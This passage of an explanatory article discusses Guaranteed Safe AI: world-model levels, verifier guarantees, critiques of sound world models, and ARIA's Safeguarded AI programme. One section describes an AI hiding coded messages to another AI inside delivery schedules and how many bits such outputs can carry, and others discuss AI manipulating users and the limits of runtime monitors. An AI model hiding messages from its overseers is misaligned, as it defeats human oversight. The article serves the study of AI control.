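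The paper's definition requires the world model to cover all effects relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", to over-approximate them. Soundness is therefore a goal, but a system can qualify without it. For example, its guarantee may be an estimate of risk that approaches the right value as computing power grows. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only the top three levels as strong. Level 8 provides a known limit on how much the check has missed so far, Level 9 provides a sound bound on the probability of failure, and Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

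### Six levels of world model

World models have their own scale, which ranks approaches by how much safety they would provide if they succeeded.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the AI's training data and design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which developers test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that people have proposed |
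| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification holds in every possible world |

The robot filters and SafePred use models at Level 1. Bengio's approach of weighing many theories belongs at Level 2, or higher if the theories pass further checks. Language models could also write world models as programs, and these might reach Level 3 if experts audited them. Level 5 needs no model because it covers claims that don't depend on the world, such as the correctness of a mathematical proof.

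Only Level 4 requires soundness by definition. At Level 3, experts could approve a warehouse model that omits forklifts if none of them thought of forklifts. Level 4 applies the condition from the traffic-light example to probabilities, with physics in place of the real light. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computation to be immense. They also point out that a molecule's toxicity cannot be determined from physics alone, because it depends on the state of human cells.

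One system can combine several levels. Engineers might have a very strong model of a sensor and a much weaker one of the people around it.

### Sets of behaviours and ranges of probabilities

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest listing possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and requiring the plan to be safe under all of these behaviours. The Munich group treats road users this way.

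Suppose an AI controls the tank from the first section. Its plan has a 5 per cent chance of setting off an alarm. If the alarm goes off, the tank overflows unless an operator closes a valve.

| Model of the operator | Highest risk of overflow |
|---|---|
| Closes the valve 95% of the time | 0.25% |
| Closes it between 80% and 100% of the time | 1% |
| May close it or ignore the alarm | 5% |

The last model requires no data about the operator, and it is sound as long as ignoring the alarm is the worst thing the operator might do. But a gate with a risk limit of 2 per cent would block the plan under this model and allow it under the other two. The middle model is less conservative, but someone has to justify its 80 per cent figure.

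Dalrymple has suggested using models of this middle kind, interval Markov decision processes, to reduce a continuous world to finitely many abstract states. One sceptic objected that the real state space is far too large to check, so any simplified version must lose precision. Dalrymple agreed that tighter bounds take more computing time but replied that even loose bounds can be sound. If they are too loose to prove a plan safe, the gate does not release the plan.

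This reply addresses the worry about safety but not usefulness. The temperature-control grid described earlier had 20,737 states with only four variables, and a power grid has vastly more variables. Dalrymple does not expect existing methods to scale either. He hopes AI will help find the proofs, and he thinks the hard part is developing a framework for assembling large world models from smaller ones.

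### The horizon formula

Dalrymple and colleagues use a simple formula to account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved a plan safe according to the model, then the plan is safe in the real world for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The table shows the result for ε = 0.001.

| Steps | Guaranteed probability of safety |
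|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

At one step per second, a thousand steps take about 17 minutes. A 99 per cent guarantee over that time would require an ε of about 0.00001. The formula is pessimistic in that it counts every model error as a violation, when many errors would be harmless.

It is also optimistic because the formula requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far, which the paper leaves implicit. Suppose a hidden fault is certain to occur at one of the thousand steps, and every step is equally likely. The chance of the fault occurring at any particular step, judged in advance, is 0.001, but the model is certain to be wrong at some point, so the guarantee is worthless.

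The paper suggests approving an AI system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again, shut down or switch to a safe mode. A short horizon makes the proof easier because the reachable sets have less time to grow, but the chance of failure still accumulates over repeated approvals. If a system is approved 100 times for ten steps each, with a 99 per cent guarantee of safety each time, the guarantee for all 1,000 steps is only about 37 per cent.

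Errors between approvals have to be caught. If a runtime monitor detected nine out of ten errors early enough for a backup controller to prevent harm, ε would in effect drop to 0.0001, and the guarantee for a thousand steps would be about 90 per cent. This calculation requires evidence for both ε and the monitor's success rate.

### Does the model have to be exact?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, supports formal verification as one approach among several. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that Guaranteed Safe AI moves the problem instead of solving it, because developers then have to show that the world model matches reality. He would prefer them to examine possible threats directly. He also denies that anyone can build sound over-approximations of the real world that are informative enough to be useful.

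Dalrymple and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write a model down, but it doesn't show that an informative sound model exists. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because a dangerous AI needs only one plan whose effects it can predict, while a gate needs a bound for every action it approves. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

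Andrew Dickson makes a more detailed case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He starts with the Perseverance mission to Mars, whose engineers used formal verification to check the rover's landing software. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so a proof about the code does not reduce the other 80 per cent.

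Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may affect it for years. Data about the starting state are also scarce. Dickson notes that a Google team spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Defenders of the proposal reply that a model must be accurate but need not be exact. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. If data about the starting state are missing, the model can use a range instead, like the 40 to 60 litres in the tank. This reply answers Dickson's argument to the extent that the argument assumes a guarantee requires an atom-by-atom simulation.

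It doesn't explain how anyone would establish the bound of 50 degrees. Defenders give the example of a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which trained in a simulator. Its developers modelled the soft rubber on the bat with three extra springs, and this was good enough for the robot to play well against people. But the defenders acknowledge that the springs have no certified error bound. The example shows that a simple model can be useful, which few critics would dispute, but it leaves open whether such a model can be sound.

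### Language and human psychology

Another critic asked what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like. This is a difficult question for advocates because they intend the proposal partly for AI systems that could manipulate their users. Road users can be modelled with sets of possible behaviours because physics limits how fast a pedestrian can move and the law limits where cars may go. No comparable rule limits what people do after reading a message. Dickson points out that someone might post a chatbot's answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger.

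Suppose the specification forbids any answer that could be followed by harm. A sound set of reader behaviours includes the possibility that the reader happens to hurt someone afterwards, so the gate must refuse every answer, even a soup recipe. The specification could instead compare the risk of sending the answer with the risk of staying silent. The model would then need an upper bound on how much an answer can change a reader's behaviour, which brings back the original question.

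Defenders accept much of this and narrow their claim. They suggest the approach for power grids and supply chains, but don't recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that their approach is feasible, but cite general-purpose AI to show that it is urgent. Defenders answer that many narrow applications could together cover a wide area, but people would still use general-purpose chatbots without these safeguards.

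An AI restricted to technical outputs could also hide messages in them. For example, a delivery schedule could contain a code meant for another AI system. Defenders propose that the verifier should demand proof that a solution is the only correct one. The AI can then choose only between giving the answer and declining, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,023 schedules are acceptable, the AI has 1,024 options, including declining, and its choice can convey up to 10 bits. A developer could limit the number of bits, but for most practical planning problems the limit would be well above one.

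### Screening DNA

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI system that would verify whether the risk of harmful uses of a DNA sequence is below a set bound. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a similar idea from Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, and says it would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Omohundro replies that the DNA machine would only have to refuse sequences missing from an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. Engineers could plausibly verify a program that compares sequences with a list. But the board would have to judge which sequences are safe, so this reply also narrows the claim. The machine would be very conservative too, refusing every new sequence until the board had approved it.

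Another reply stays closer to the original ambition. A virus has to get into a cell, so without simulating a whole body, a verifier could check every protein the virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells and reject any sequence that might help it enter. This is an over-approximation because it would also block some useful gene therapies, and its proponents openly accept these false alarms.

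The method would need sound bounds on how proteins interact, and its proponents concede that the full plan is beyond current capabilities. The method also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which someone could use gene editing to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a human cell.

One defender accuses Dickson of attacking a straw man, since the 2024 paper also suggests narrower devices, such as a DNA machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This criticism is fair for those devices, but the paper also includes the broader screening system, and Dickson's objections apply to that.

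### Monitors and backup controllers

Hatfield-Dodds thinks that runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. This objection can be answered by saying that the guarantee is relative to a model. No observation would ever contradict a model that is sound relative to the world, but nobody can be sure that a model is sound in this sense, so monitoring is still useful. The word "guaranteed" then overstates what the method delivers. One researcher who works on the approach has suggested that the name is a misnomer if the method is only one of several layers of defence.

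Defenders also propose adding a backup controller and, like the Munich group, verifying only that, a few steps from now, it could still bring the system to safety. This handles long horizons well when a safe state is within reach. But a backup controller cannot take back a message that someone has read or recapture a pathogen that has escaped. The monitor has the same limitation, because it can prevent harm only if it detects a discrepancy first.

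Dickson also argues that someone who buys a DNA machine and receives a proof about it cannot easily tell whether the machine matches the one in the proof or has a hidden back door. Defenders suggest cryptographic authentication and trustworthy hardware, which could reduce the need for inspection, but somebody still has to establish that the hardware is trustworthy.

### The £59 million programme

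Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body, gave Dalrymple the chance to develop the idea as the first director of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's original thesis, from early 2024, set the technical aim of showing that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The political aim was for this to help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

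Work on the Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and had three parts. Some teams would create the languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit would receive £18 million to develop machine learning that could use these tools. Other teams would apply the results to real problems. Nine UK teams received funding for this applied work, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

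One of the application projects deals with electricity networks. AI agents could coordinate when homes and businesses use power, which would save money on new cables. The University of Oxford's *Sageflex Safeguarded AI Agents for Grid Edge Flexibility* explains that network operators don't adopt this kind of AI because it lacks safety guarantees.

Over-approximation remains an explicit aim of the theory teams. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes their ultimate goal as a mathematical language in which people can "formally model and soundly over approximate" a wide range of domains. Alessandro Abate and Mirco Giacobbe, who helped develop neural abstractions, each lead a project that was active in September 2026.

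### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning phase. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would arrive without its help. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant for the main grant would succeed. When the agency's chief technology officer asked whether they could simply stop, he quickly agreed.

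ARIA then dropped the second phase of the applications work, which would have funded systems that control physical processes. This phase was meant to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper cannot control a system that people can use without it, so the third premise from the first section, that no action bypasses the gate, had become less realistic.

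Between November 2025 and May 2026, Dalrymple became technical adviser and Nora Ammann replaced him as director. Ammann had helped run the programme from the start and is an author of the 2024 paper. In *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, she sets out a new thesis for the programme. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. Under the new thesis, the programme puts the £18 million into the tools and turns first to cybersecurity, with the broader aim of making society more resilient.

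None of these reasons is a finding about whether sound world models are feasible. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning phase and the physical applications before either had run, so neither produced evidence for or against Hatfield-Dodds's view. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices among the fields the programme hopes to reach. However, the pivot weakens the case for gatekeepers as a general policy for AI, because that policy depended on developers agreeing to use them.

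### What the new tools should do

The 2026 thesis describes software in which many AI agents write models and proofs while people check the specifications and assumptions. The underlying language should be able to express discrete and continuous systems, known probabilities, and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. The thesis also emphasises certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check.

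One type of certificate, called a supermartingale, works as follows. The AI searches for a function V that gives every state a number of at least 0 and every unsafe state a number of at least 1. The verifier then checks that, from every safe state s,

the average of V after the next step ≤ V(s)

for every probability distribution that the world model allows. If V is 0.02 at the start, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 2 per cent. To see why, stop each run when it reaches an unsafe state. If more than 2 per cent of runs ended that way, the average of V would exceed 0.02, but the condition prevents the average from rising.

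The verifier checks one step at a time without computing a reachable set, so this method avoids the growing errors seen in the aircraft and spacecraft analyses. The bound covers any number of steps, but it holds only relative to the world model, and the horizon formula still applies to errors in that model.

As AI progresses, such searches should take much less work. As an example of what AI can now do, Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 independently rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics program, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but doubted that it would do much for modelling before it surpassed human experts. Faster programming weakens his argument about the labour of writing a model, but it doesn't supply missing measurements of human cells or show that a model has left nothing out.

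### Cybersecurity first

Cybersecurity suits these tools because programs have a written semantics, as Astrée's developers found with flight software. HACMS, an earlier American programme, showed that the idea could work. Its verified components, including the operating system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the proofs took a lot of human effort, which Ammann expects AI to reduce.

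Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control, whose connections now often run over the internet. A proof gives an AI system better feedback than a set of tests because the AI has to show that its code is correct in every case, not just the ones tested.

Public results from applications are still modest. The programme's page highlights a project on drug supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. On that page, ARIA reports no measured safety result for the project, such as the share of unsafe plans that a gate stopped or the share of safe plans that it refused. The first-phase projects were to continue to their scheduled end.

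A call for cybersecurity projects closed in July 2026. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has not yet announced the successful teams but is accepting further proposals on a rolling basis. The teams will work in eight-week cycles to build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and a separate team of testers will attack each system. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann has left open whether it will call for applications again that year.

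The attacks will test whether the proofs rest on realistic assumptions about hardware, users and intruders. They are unlikely to settle the dispute over world models, because Hatfield-Dodds already favours using AI to write verified software. He doubts that the method extends to biology and human behaviour, and a secure firewall would provide little evidence about either.
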